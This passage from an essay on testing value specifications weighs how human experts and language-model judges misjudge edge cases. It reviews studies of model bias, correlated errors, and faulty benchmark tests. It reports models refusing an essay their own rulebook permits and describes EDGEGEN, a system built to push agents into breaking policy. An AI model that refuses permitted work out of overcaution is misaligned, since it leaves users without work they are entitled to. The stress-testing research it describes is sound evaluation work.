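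Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that experts may be better at resisting particular influences, but that only experiments can show which ones. Training may do so little because a philosopher who misjudges the boxcar case never finds out, whereas a chess player learns that a move was bad by losing the game. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might work better than instruction in logic, though it is hard to see where feedback on edge cases would come from.

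Retesting an expert also won't reveal a bias that comes from the expert's personality. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* that experts' judgments about free will varied with their personalities. A search with a single expert judge would tend to collect the cases where that person's personality most affects the judgment.

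### Language models as judges

Developers have good reason to have a language model judge 100,000 cases, since nobody wants to read that many. The idea looks promising on ordinary cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. But a search would find the cases where the model and people disagree. If the relation between the two sets of ratings is linear with normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.95 leaves errors with a standard deviation about 0.31 times that of the human ratings. The largest error in 100,000 cases would then be about 1.4 standard deviations of the human ratings, enough to make an average action look distinctly bad. The article also predicts that models will react less than people do when changing a few words alters a scenario's meaning,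 and a search makes many of its variants by changing a few words.

A model may also have biases that few people share. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with human participants on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to 285 people and four models (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also leaned towards answering "no", so swapping which option "yes" stood for could reverse their advice. 404 Media reports that the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. The biases persisted in a second study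 with reworded dilemmas and in a third that used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

Suppose such a model had to test a formula that values total pleasure. It might answer "no" both when asked whether the drugged world is better and when asked whether it is worse. Its preference for inaction would also make the formula look wrong whenever the formula favoured action. The model would condemn forced bliss, as most people do, but it might also condemn a hospital for giving a useful drug to patients who had asked for it.

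The models in that study are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of nine or ten pairs, whether or not it reasoned at length first. But ten pairs are too few to establish the low error rate that a search requires, because a model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all pairs would still be consistent on all ten about one time in eighteen.

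More extensive tests on somewhat older models show that the kind of rewording matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum in eleven ways. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling a story from another point of view, in the first or third person and without the forum's usual vocabulary, altered 24.3%. Two human reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all of them preserved the moral conflict. Someone who writes the cases a model judges can therefore influence its verdicts a good deal without changing the events described.

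The format of the question had an even larger effect. Models often changed their verdicts when they explained their reasoning first instead of afterward, or when the instructions were moved, and structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that responses could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A simple remedy is to vary the labels and the order and discard verdicts that depend on them.

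It would also help if a model could indicate which cases it has no answer to. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting accurate answers from a model without relying on people to label the hard examples. One test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores. None did this reliably on the older Llama models they used, so a confident score is poor evidence that a moral case has an answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that in earlier research, models matched people on clear cases but showed uncertainty or exaggerated biases on complex ones.

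### Whether a second model helps

Using one model to write cases and another to judge them adds little protection if both make the same mistakes. A generator that misunderstands consent may write a case that makes sense only under that misunderstanding, and a judge from the same family may miss the error. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini rewrite their dilemmas but kept it off the panel of judges, because models can favour their own text.

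*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors. Choosing a judge from another company might therefore help, but choosing the best model from each company could undo the benefit.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the loss for panels of models that choose the better of two responses. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

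$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Their main panel used five small models with two styles of prompt each, and its ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate on the main dataset, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three of them were worth only 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

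These three models come from different companies. Leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. Among the small models, Hossain and colleagues found a clear family effect on one dataset but not on the main one. To test whether a common training method explained the shared errors, they applied it to three small models. The correlation fell slightly instead of rising.

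If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the second judge would repeat about 56% of the first one's false alarms on the 100,000 candidates, and only 14% of the cases that both flagged would be real flaws. The average correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. With that correlation and the same error rates as in the example, the share of real flaws would rise to about 53%. But small models make more errors than the judges in the example. The ones that compared responses directly chose correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so much of the gain would disappear. The figures also come from preference datasets, and errors on strange moral cases could be more or less correlated.

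A quite different kind of automated judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a separate decision model, even when given instructions meant to prevent some of them. Shared training or overly literal reading may be the cause. But some of the "errors" may instead reflect disagreement among the human raters, or unwritten conventions that the raters followed and the models didn't know.

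Adding people to the panel restores some independence if they judge before seeing the model's answer. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley dilemmas shifted users' judgments more than they realized. A person who reads the model's explanation first may repeat its mistake and appear to confirm it.

### When the searcher is the better judge

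People who know nothing about a search are more independent, but they may misunderstand the case. A reader who has spent a minute on forced bliss could easily miss that the drug shortens nobody's life. In a discussion of Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment, a reader suggested that people who object to the fisherman "being killed" may be assuming that someone intends to kill him. The reply was that nothing in the case suggests such an intention, so philosophers who resist the framing may understand the case better. Bunzl likewise saw a plain answer in the case of the two nerve cells because he had examined it more closely than Lewis had.

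The selection effect is also weaker when the specification's structure determines which cases people judge. Total pleasure has no term for refusal, so it must rank two worlds equally if they contain the same pleasure and differ only in whether the patients agreed to the drug. Anyone can derive this from the formula before asking people to judge the case. Suppose that a critic derives twenty such cases, that five are real flaws, and that the judge has the same error rates as before. On average, the judge would correctly flag 4.75 cases and wrongly flag 0.15, so about 97% of the flagged cases would be real flaws. The critic does better because a larger share of the candidates are flaws, and because nobody has chosen them from a huge pool for how strongly the judge reacts to them.

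The critic's own reactions still have some influence. The formula also omits the colour of the patients' pyjamas, but critics choose refusal as the counterexample because they already expect people to care about it. They may have privately considered and dropped dozens of other omissions. Structure can also lead straight to cases that the concept doesn't decide, such as the splitting computer. But if a critic says in advance which omissions to test and reports every result, the judge's errors have far less influence on which cases people hear about.

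## How often searches return faulty or unclear cases

Estimating how many false alarms a search should return requires assuming error rates. Several research teams have instead reviewed real cases to see whether the system under test or the case itself was at fault. Most of them studied software or text, where researchers can often establish the right answer independently, so their results apply to values only by analogy. The main study of values relied on language models for its judgments.

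### Values: disagreement over a published rulebook

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models on requests that set pairs of values against each other. They analysed a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, and at least two models diverged significantly in over 220,000 of them. In more than 70,000, the divergence was much stronger, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. These counts don't show how often ordinary users would see such disagreement, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke it. For each neutral request, they also had a model write versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the two values.

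Disagreement between models doesn't by itself show that a rulebook is flawed, particularly when the models come from four companies with different rules. The more informative test checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own rulebook, using 1,000 random scenarios and 1,000 on which those five models had disagreed.

| Verdict on the five answers | Random scenarios | Scenarios that divided the five models |
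|---|---|---|
| All passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers found that all five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. These failures include answers that the judges called ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues argue that when every answer breaks the rules, this suggests a fault in the rules themselves. If the rules are clear, at least one of five widely differing answers should comply. In one scenario, someone asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. One model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges decided that both had broken rules requiring an objective point of view and no agenda, but it is hard to say what an objective answer would have been.

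But a unanimous failure can also come from the models' training. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the rulebook tells them to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion and gives a similar example involving tobacco companies. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between this rule and the rules on factual accuracy. It may equally be that the rule was clear and training had made every model too cautious to follow it.

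The table gives some support to this second explanation. Among the scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of the divisive ones. Most of the rise in unanimous failure therefore comes from models failing more often overall. The rulebook may still contribute, because unanimous failure should be rarer when the models' answers differ widely.

In the 77% of divisive scenarios where some answers passed, it was evidently possible to comply, so the more likely causes are differences in training and mistakes by the judges. In the remaining 17.9%, the rulebook allowed every answer. In one, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues count this as a lack of detail in the rulebook. It could also be reasonable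 discretion, since a rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of acceptable answers. In their summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues say the question about internet prices has no objectively correct answer.

All these percentages depend on the judges, who often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 to 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5%. Their agreement scored 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table uses the majority verdict of the three judges. If one judge's objection is enough to count an answer as a failure, the rate of unanimous failure where models disagreed most rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

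The researchers read through these disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a list of other topics. The rules don't settle whether that answer was acceptable. The o3 judge passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate.

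Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values came from conversations with Claude, that Claude models did most of the scoring, and that gaps in the rulebook may not be the only cause of the divergence. They suggest adding human feedback. Until someone does, the 5.1% is best read as the share of divisive scenarios in which a person should look for a flaw in the rulebook.

### Text: examples that fool people too

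Researchers who study language models encountered faulty cases years ago while looking for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make a model answer wrongly without changing the right answer. For instance, writing "fo01ish" for "foolish" may confuse a model but not a reader. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied fourteen methods of producing such examples to five standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative.

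The team kept only examples that fooled several models, limited how far the wording could change, and had people check the results. Only about 10% of the generated examples kept their original label according to at least four of five annotators. The rest had either changed the meaning of the text or misled the annotators too. A program that keeps altering a sentence until the model's answer flips can easily change the correct answer as well. A search that rewords a moral case until a specification looks wrong runs the same risk, because the new wording may change what happens in the case.

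The models still had serious weaknesses. The average score of one leading model fell from 93 to 42 on a set made up of the examples that passed the checks and some written by people.

Wang and colleagues filtered out ambiguous examples, but researchers can also keep them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a classifier that detects injuries in snippets of text. The researchers repeatedly attacked the classifier and retrained it on the examples they found. Contractors labelled each snippet as injurious, non-injurious or "Unsure". In training, the researchers counted every "Unsure" as injurious because they wanted a cautious classifier.

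Labeling undecided snippets as injuries is sensible for a safety filter, but it hides the difference between clear injuries and cases that people couldn't decide. If the researchers had scored attacks with the same labels, an undecided snippet that got past the classifier would have counted as a classifier failure, even though nobody had called it an injury.

### Software: faulty tests and silent descriptions

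SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 problems from real software projects. In each one, a model tries to fix a reported fault, and tests check whether the program then behaves as it should. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, even if every other problem is sound. People had been comparing models using scores that counted some correct answers as failures.

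In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) separated several kinds of fault while preparing detailed descriptions of 165 applications. Coding agents (language models that can write files and run programs) wrote tests and new programs from each description. Whenever a test failed on the real application or a new program failed the existing tests, another model judged what had caused the failure.

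| Fault | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Contradictory description | The description states something that conflicts with what the real application does |
| Silent description | The description is missing something or is ambiguous |
| Bad test | The test demands something that the description doesn't imply |
| Bad program | The description is clear and the new program doesn't follow it |
| Error | The failure came from the testing environment, such as a missing file |
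| Unknown | There isn't enough information to decide |

To report a contradiction, the model had to quote the offending sentence exactly, and the researchers' system rejected the verdict if that sentence wasn't in the description. If the description didn't mention something, the model had to label it "silent". The researchers then corrected the description and repeated the process until they attributed fewer than 5% of the failures of newly written tests to the description.

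Someone testing a value specification could adopt the same rule about quotation. A critic who claims that a rulebook permits forced bliss should be able to point to the rule that permits it. The derivation premise fails for both bad tests and silent descriptions, because in each case the specification doesn't give the verdict the tester attributes to it.

The table has no row for cases without a right answer. Egashira and colleagues didn't need one because they treated the real application's behaviour as correct, and an application always does something. People who test value specifications can only check them against human judgments, which may be unsettled.

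When agents worked from the finished descriptions, 88% of the tests they wrote were valid, meaning the real application passed them. The figure ranged from 74% for the weakest of six models to 96% for Claude Opus 5. Machine-written cases are therefore no longer routinely faulty, at least when the writer has a full description and isn't trying to fool a model. On thirty applications, 86.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were valid with the detailed descriptions, but only 75.4% were valid with the developers' own documentation, which led to three times as many failures per test caused by missing information.

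Valid tests can still miss most flaws. The researchers also made thousands of broken versions of the applications, each violating one requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's caught 37.7%. Letting Sol also run the real application raised the share of its tests that were valid from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its tests caught almost no more of the broken versions. They tended to cover the main functions and leave out unusual combinations of inputs. A cautious critic of a value specification could likewise report only sound counterexamples and overlook most of the flaws.

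### Checking the successes as well

*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to lead agents to break a set of rules. It extracts rules from a policy document, chooses some for an imaginary user to challenge, and finds database records that fit the scenario. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie, although the shop allows exchanges only within the same type of product. A language model judges whether the agent handled the request correctly.

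The researchers checked these judgments by hand for 27 failed runs, drawn from airline customer service and device-management tasks. The agent was at fault in 19 of them. Of the other eight, six had an invalid task, one had a database that violated the policy, and one was misjudged. So the agent wasn't at fault in 30% of the failures, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 48%.

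They also checked twenty runs that had received full marks, and only ten deserved them. The criteria were wrong or too loose in four of the rest, the judge made a mistake in three, and the task left out necessary details in three. Examining only the failures would miss these problems. An adversarial search for flaws in a value specification misses similar problems because it discards the cases where the specification and the judge appear to agree.

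Some faults arise when the system extracts rules, before there is a case to judge. It extracted forty rules from the airline's policy, and four were wrong. One forbade passengers to exceed their free baggage allowance, but the actual policy let them pay $50 for each extra bag. A task based on that rule could penalise an agent for correctly selling someone a bag. Similarly, a critic who misreads a rule in a value specification can produce many counterexamples to a rule the specification doesn't contain.

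### Which rates can be compared

The percentages in these audits answer different questions, because each is a share of something different.

| Study | Share of what | Faulty or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial texts produced to fool models | About 90% |
| OpenAI | Problems that models often failed | At least 59.4% |
| Abichandani and colleagues | Failed runs | 30% |
| Abichandani and colleagues | Runs with full marks | 50% |
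| Egashira and colleagues | All tests that agents wrote | 12% |

OpenAI's figure and the 30% for failed runs are the most comparable, since both measure how often the case is at fault when a model fails. But OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions will cause repeated failures however good the models are. Abichandani and colleagues sampled individual failed runs, which may have been one-off mistakes by the agent. The 90% and the 12% are even less comparable. Wang and colleagues chose texts because models had answered them wrongly, while Egashira and colleagues counted every test, whether or not it had caught anything.

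The table omits the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, because the study didn't measure how many of them were faulty. Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the materials and methods of judging stay largely the same. For instance, the two kinds of documentation given to GPT-5.6 Sol show that a less complete description leads to more invalid tests. None of these results gives a percentage that can be applied to a search for counterexamples to total pleasure.

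### What an inconclusive verdict costs and gains

A judge who has to answer "flawed" or "sound" will sometimes guess. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) measured what happens when a system can also answer "inconclusive". They used altered versions of 349 software tasks, in which the tests contradicted the task description, so they knew that every altered task was faulty. One model turned each description into an exact specification without seeing the tests, a second translated the tests into the same formal language, and a third matched the two. A proof checker then checked whether they conflicted.

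With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, the system detected 57.0% of the conflicts, missed 8.1% and was inconclusive about 34.9%. It also reported conflicts in 6.0% of the original tasks. For comparison, the researchers had the same model judge each task directly five times and took the majority answer. The direct judge detected 60.2% of the conflicts and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the original tasks, but it missed the other 39.8% of the conflicts because it never answered "inconclusive", although it was allowed to.

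The trade-off is clearer with a realistic mixture of tasks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and that both methods perform as they did in the study, where SpecGuard reported a conflict or was inconclusive on about 24% of the original tasks. The results would then be as follows.

| Verdict | SpecGuard | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 111 tasks, 57 of them faulty | 81 tasks, 60 of them faulty |
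| Inconclusive | 197 tasks, 35 of them faulty | None |
| No conflict | 692 tasks, 8 of them faulty | 919 tasks, 40 of them faulty |

SpecGuard's main advantage is that its "no conflict" verdicts are more trustworthy. About 1% of the tasks it clears are faulty, compared with about 4% for the direct judge. However, somebody has to examine 197 inconclusive tasks, of which 162 are sound.

A question can have an answer even when the verdict is inconclusive. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned something the description never mentioned, and Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right verdict there. One such description was about stacking matrices, while the altered test changed an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. The description doesn't mention multiplication, but 8 is still wrong. These 51 tasks produced only about a quarter of the inconclusive verdicts. About three-fifths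 came from tasks whose descriptions directly covered the tested behaviour, so in those cases the system failed to reach an available answer.

The system was also sometimes too quick to report a conflict. It did so in about 40% of its runs on the 51 tasks whose descriptions didn't mention the behavior being tested. The researchers scored these verdicts as correct because they knew the tests had been altered, but a description can't contradict a test of something it never mentions. The model that wrote the specification could read the existing code and may have used it to fill the gap. Someone who defends total pleasure as the measure of value by adding a rule for counting minds fills a gap in much the same way.

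Formal proof gave only limited protection against such mistakes. An expert reviewed 60 of the proofs and found that 52 faithfully represented the task, two were weak and six were spurious. In one case, the proof would have come out the same whatever the test required. The proof checker can establish that two formal statements conflict, but not that they preserve the meaning of the original description and test. Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, none came from the proof checker and 69% came from the step that matched the specification to the test.

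Conflicts that nobody had planted were harder to settle. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 from public software projects, and people had confirmed that each was genuine. The system detected nine, missed one and gave inconclusive results for twelve.

How a search treats unclear cases also affects what it can reveal about values. Suppose judges can't say whether the total-pleasure formula is right about the half-split computer. Zhang and colleagues grouped ambiguous answers with failures, so under their scoring the case would count against the formula. Wang and colleagues' filter would remove it. A separate "inconclusive" category would keep the case without counting it for or against the formula.

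## Tests that separate a flaw from a misjudged or undecided case

If judges mark a case "inconclusive", nobody counts it wrongly, but it still needs a diagnosis. So does a case that they firmly hold against the specification. Six tests can help:

1. Recalculate the specification's verdict.
2. Complete the description, and remove features that could cause the reaction by themselves.
3. Vary the order, the wording and the starting point.
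4. Let independent judges answer "no verdict" and state how confident they are.
5. Look for an ordinary case with the same fault.
6. See whether disagreement shrinks when judges have more information and time to reflect.

Each of these tests can mislead. The search for an ordinary case deserves the most weight, because a critic who finds one no longer needs the bizarre case to refute the specification.

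### Checking the case before the judgment

Recalculating the verdict tests the derivation premise. In the forced bliss case, someone might object that the drug could shorten the patients' lives, and that the total-pleasure formula would then forbid it. But the drug raises the intensity of their pleasure from 2 to 9, so the formula still favours it as long as the patients keep more than two-ninths of their remaining time. Even if the drug cut forty remaining years to ten, total pleasure would rise from 80 to 90.

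If the disputed verdict disappears when the case is recalculated, the critic has misapplied the specification. If the formula gives a number only after someone adds a rule, as with the half-split computer, the verdict depends on that rule. Recalculation can mislead when a defender counts effects that the case excludes, such as dread among future patients.

The next step is to complete the description and remove anything else that could explain the reaction. People who condemn the hospital may be reacting partly to the drugged bliss itself, not just to its being forced on people who refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study by Inglis in which participants at a Chinese university imagined every sentient being connected to a machine that produces a constant high, like that of heroin. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should want to achieve, although the question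 didn't mention anyone refusing.

Comparing this hospital with one whose patients asked for the drug can detect this. If people condemn both hospitals equally, total pleasure may still be the wrong value specification, but the critic has named the wrong flaw.

Removing a feature can also remove what people care about. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less artificial options, including a pill. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. The machinery may have put people off, but the pill also changes only how people feel and lets them keep perceiving the real world, so it may not take away what they valued.

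### Changing the starting point

Since order and wording can affect a judgment, judges should see the case in several versions. The starting point matters too, because people tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of the customers with less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

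Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present situation. Preferring the status quo isn't always inappropriate, though. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. They may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be a mistake.

The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. If people think that raising some quantity would make things worse, we ask whether lowering it would make things better. If they reject both changes, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few levels in a wide range can have that property, so without an explanation we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people expect bad consequences from it, but few would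 want to lower intelligence.

Suppose a specification based on total pleasure ranks a safe change that would make everyone 10% happier as an improvement, and people object. If they would also object to making everyone 10% less happy and can't explain why the present level is best, the mismatch probably comes from their judgment. Bostrom and Ord consider four possible good explanations: evolution may have found the best level already, changing it may be expensive, the possible losses may exceed the possible gains, or the change may be so radical that it replaces a person with someone else. Expense would be a good reason not to make everybody four inches taller, for instance, because the extra height would bring no obvious benefit to offset the cost of new clothes and buildings.

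The test is less conclusive for large changes, which edge cases often involve. It also doesn't work when a quantity can't go any lower, as when a hospital already overrides no refusals.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test. Imagine that poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy restores it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord infer that the therapy would probably have been good even if there had never been any poison. In this example, two ideas of the status quo conflict: the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes.

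We can change the starting point of forced bliss in a similar way by imagining that an automatic pump has given the patients the drug for a year and will continue unless somebody switches it off. The drugged state is now the status quo in both senses. If people still think it would be better to stop the pump, status quo bias can't explain their judgment. If they would rather leave it running, we should have less confidence in their original objection. But a year of bliss may have changed what the patients want, which would make this a different case.

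### Giving judges a third answer

A forced choice can make an undecided group look divided. Suppose 60 of 100 judges say that world A is worse than world B, and 40 say the opposite. All 100 may have settled views, or 20 may be sure that A is worse while the other 80 guess and split evenly. If judges could also answer "no verdict", the first group would still split 60 to 40, but in the second group, 20 would choose A and 80 would give no verdict.

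Software researchers have designed a protocol with a third answer. It is called TiCoder, and it helps programmers turn an informal request into something exact. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number gone. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, describe how the protocol works:

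1. A language model writes many candidate programs, and many tests that each propose an output for some input.
2. TiCoder chooses a test and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
3. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. After "yes", TiCoder discards the programs that give a different output. After "no", it discards those that give the proposed one. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
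5. TiCoder then chooses another test, until it reaches a limit or runs out of tests.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, choose the tests that divide the remaining programs most evenly. If $G_t^+$ is the set of programs that pass test *t* and $G_t^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s(t)=\frac{\min(|G_t^+|,\,|G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|,\,|G_t^-|)}.$$

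The same method could compare admissible readings of a value concept. For example, nine readings of a good life might give pleasure a weight of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and give meaning the rest. All nine rank a life with 9 points of pleasure and 8 of meaning above one with 2 and 3, so asking which of those lives is better scores 0 and isn't worth doing. Five readings rank a life with 100 points of pleasure and 0 of meaning above one with 40 and 50, and four rank it below, so asking about that pair scores 0.8. If people answer that neither ranking is right or wrong, all nine readings remain, as they should when the concept doesn't decide the comparison.

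Lahiri and colleagues give three reasons for answering "undefined" to a test, and each resembles a problem with edge cases. The test may apply a square root function to −4 when the function isn't meant to handle negative numbers, much as a question about total pleasure may be applied to a case with no definite number of minds. The test may also be garbled, or its answer may depend on something unstated, as with a test that today is Sunday. Only the first reason resembles a case that the concept fails to decide, so a survey about values should let people report an unclear description separately from an undecided case. It should also offer "equally good" as a separate answer, because someone who chooses it has reached a verdict.

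There is little evidence on how people would use the third answer. Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with fifteen programmers, most of them from universities. In one version, users judged whether each proposed output was right, and in another they supplied the output themselves. Neither version let them answer "undefined". That answer was available only in the automated experiments, where a reference program replaced the user.

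The trial does show why the form of the question matters. Participants judged the final programs correctly 84% of the time when they only approved or rejected outputs, compared with 64% when they supplied outputs and 40% without TiCoder. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might not have noticed if the proposed answer had been wrong. People judging a specification should therefore give their own verdict before they see the specification's.

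A wrong answer in TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential in practice to let people skip a question. But people may also choose "no verdict" to avoid a hard question. The judges must be able to restate the case correctly and give the same answer after more thought before a large share of "no verdict" answers is good evidence that the concept doesn't decide the case.

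### The same fault in an ordinary case

Lahiri describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an automated check found that an empty result always satisfied it. The specification has the same fault with ordinary results, because it never requires the program to return all the shared elements. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts [2], although the right answer is [2, 3]. The specification is therefore wrong even if we dismiss the empty result as a freak case.

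The example of the drugged patients can help in the same way. The total-pleasure specification has no term for refusal, so we should look for an ordinary case where refusal matters.

Suppose a care home resident refuses a mild medicine that would lift her mood, and a nurse stirs it into her tea for a week. The medicine has no side effects and raises her pleasure from 4 to 5 during her sixteen waking hours a day, a gain of 112 units over the week. She dies a month later of an unrelated illness without finding out, and the nurse never tells anyone. Judged by total pleasure, this history is better than one in which the nurse respected her refusal. Most people would probably disagree, and with some confidence. Many care homes have rules against hiding medicine from residents who are able to refuse it, so people had views on such cases long before anyone searched for counterexamples to a formula.

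If surveys confirm that judgment, the refutation no longer depends on the hospital case. A defender can't object that moral judgment doesn't work on unfamiliar cases, because this one is familiar. By Lewis's rule, a theory that contradicts a firm judgment about such a case is in serious trouble. The selection of errors is also a smaller problem, because the critic derived the case from what the formula leaves out.

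Features are harder to separate in an ordinary case. People may condemn the nurse because hiding medicine is usually dangerous and she couldn't know it would go well. The critic should therefore ask people to compare the two completed histories and leave the nurse's conduct aside. The hospital case is still useful because it separates the features more sharply, while the care home case is easier to judge. If people gave the same verdict on both, it would be hard to explain away.

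The resident also has to lose some pleasure when the nurse respects her refusal. If both histories contained equal pleasure, even someone who thought that pleasure was probably all that mattered would have a reason to prefer the one without the secret medicine, because they might be wrong and the choice would sacrifice no pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem. In the care home case, people who side with the resident have to accept that she loses 112 units of pleasure.

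The ordinary case can refute the formula without settling the bizarre one. Suppose a designer revises total pleasure by subtracting 200 units for each refusal overridden. Under the new formula, the nurse is wrong but the hospital is still justified, because each patient there gains 7 units an hour, or 817,600 over twenty years of sixteen-hour days. The original formula is wrong whether or not the hospital is justified, but we need further evidence to show that no amount of pleasure, or only a much larger amount, could justify overriding a refusal.

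Some flaws have no ordinary counterpart. Newton's laws are extremely accurate for cars and cricket balls but fail badly near the speed of light, and a value specification could fail in the same way. Suppose a program stores the intensity of pain as a number from 0 to 1,000, and by mistake records anything higher as zero. If no human pain has ever reached 1,000, the program gives the right answer in every familiar case, but it would treat a machine that inflicted pain of 1,001 as harmless.

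Failing to find an ordinary counterpart therefore doesn't show that a specification is sound. We can still be confident that the pain example reveals a flaw, because ordinary cases support the principle that more intense pain is worse, other things being equal, and nothing suggests that the principle stops holding at 1,000. A critic can check this with a series of cases that gradually become more extreme. If people firmly accept the principle at every step, it is reasonable to apply it to the extreme case. If they become uncertain along the way, the extreme case could show a real flaw or a limit of the concept, and we can't determine which by searching for a counterpart.

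### Information and reflection

The last test is to give judges the missing facts, the arguments of people who disagree, and more time. If they come to agree that the specification is wrong, that is evidence of a flaw. If they now accept its verdict, they had probably misjudged the case. If two groups of judges understand each other and still disagree firmly, they may value different things. If most judges still have no verdict, the concept probably doesn't decide the case.

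This test misleads when people agree for the wrong reasons. Students may learn from a textbook which answer is respectable, and a confident speaker can persuade a group. Giving people more time may not help much, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found when they made philosophers wait before answering. It is therefore better for judges to write down their answers and reasons privately, before and after the discussion. Someone who changes their answer should be able to say which fact or argument changed it.

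### The experience machine, test by test

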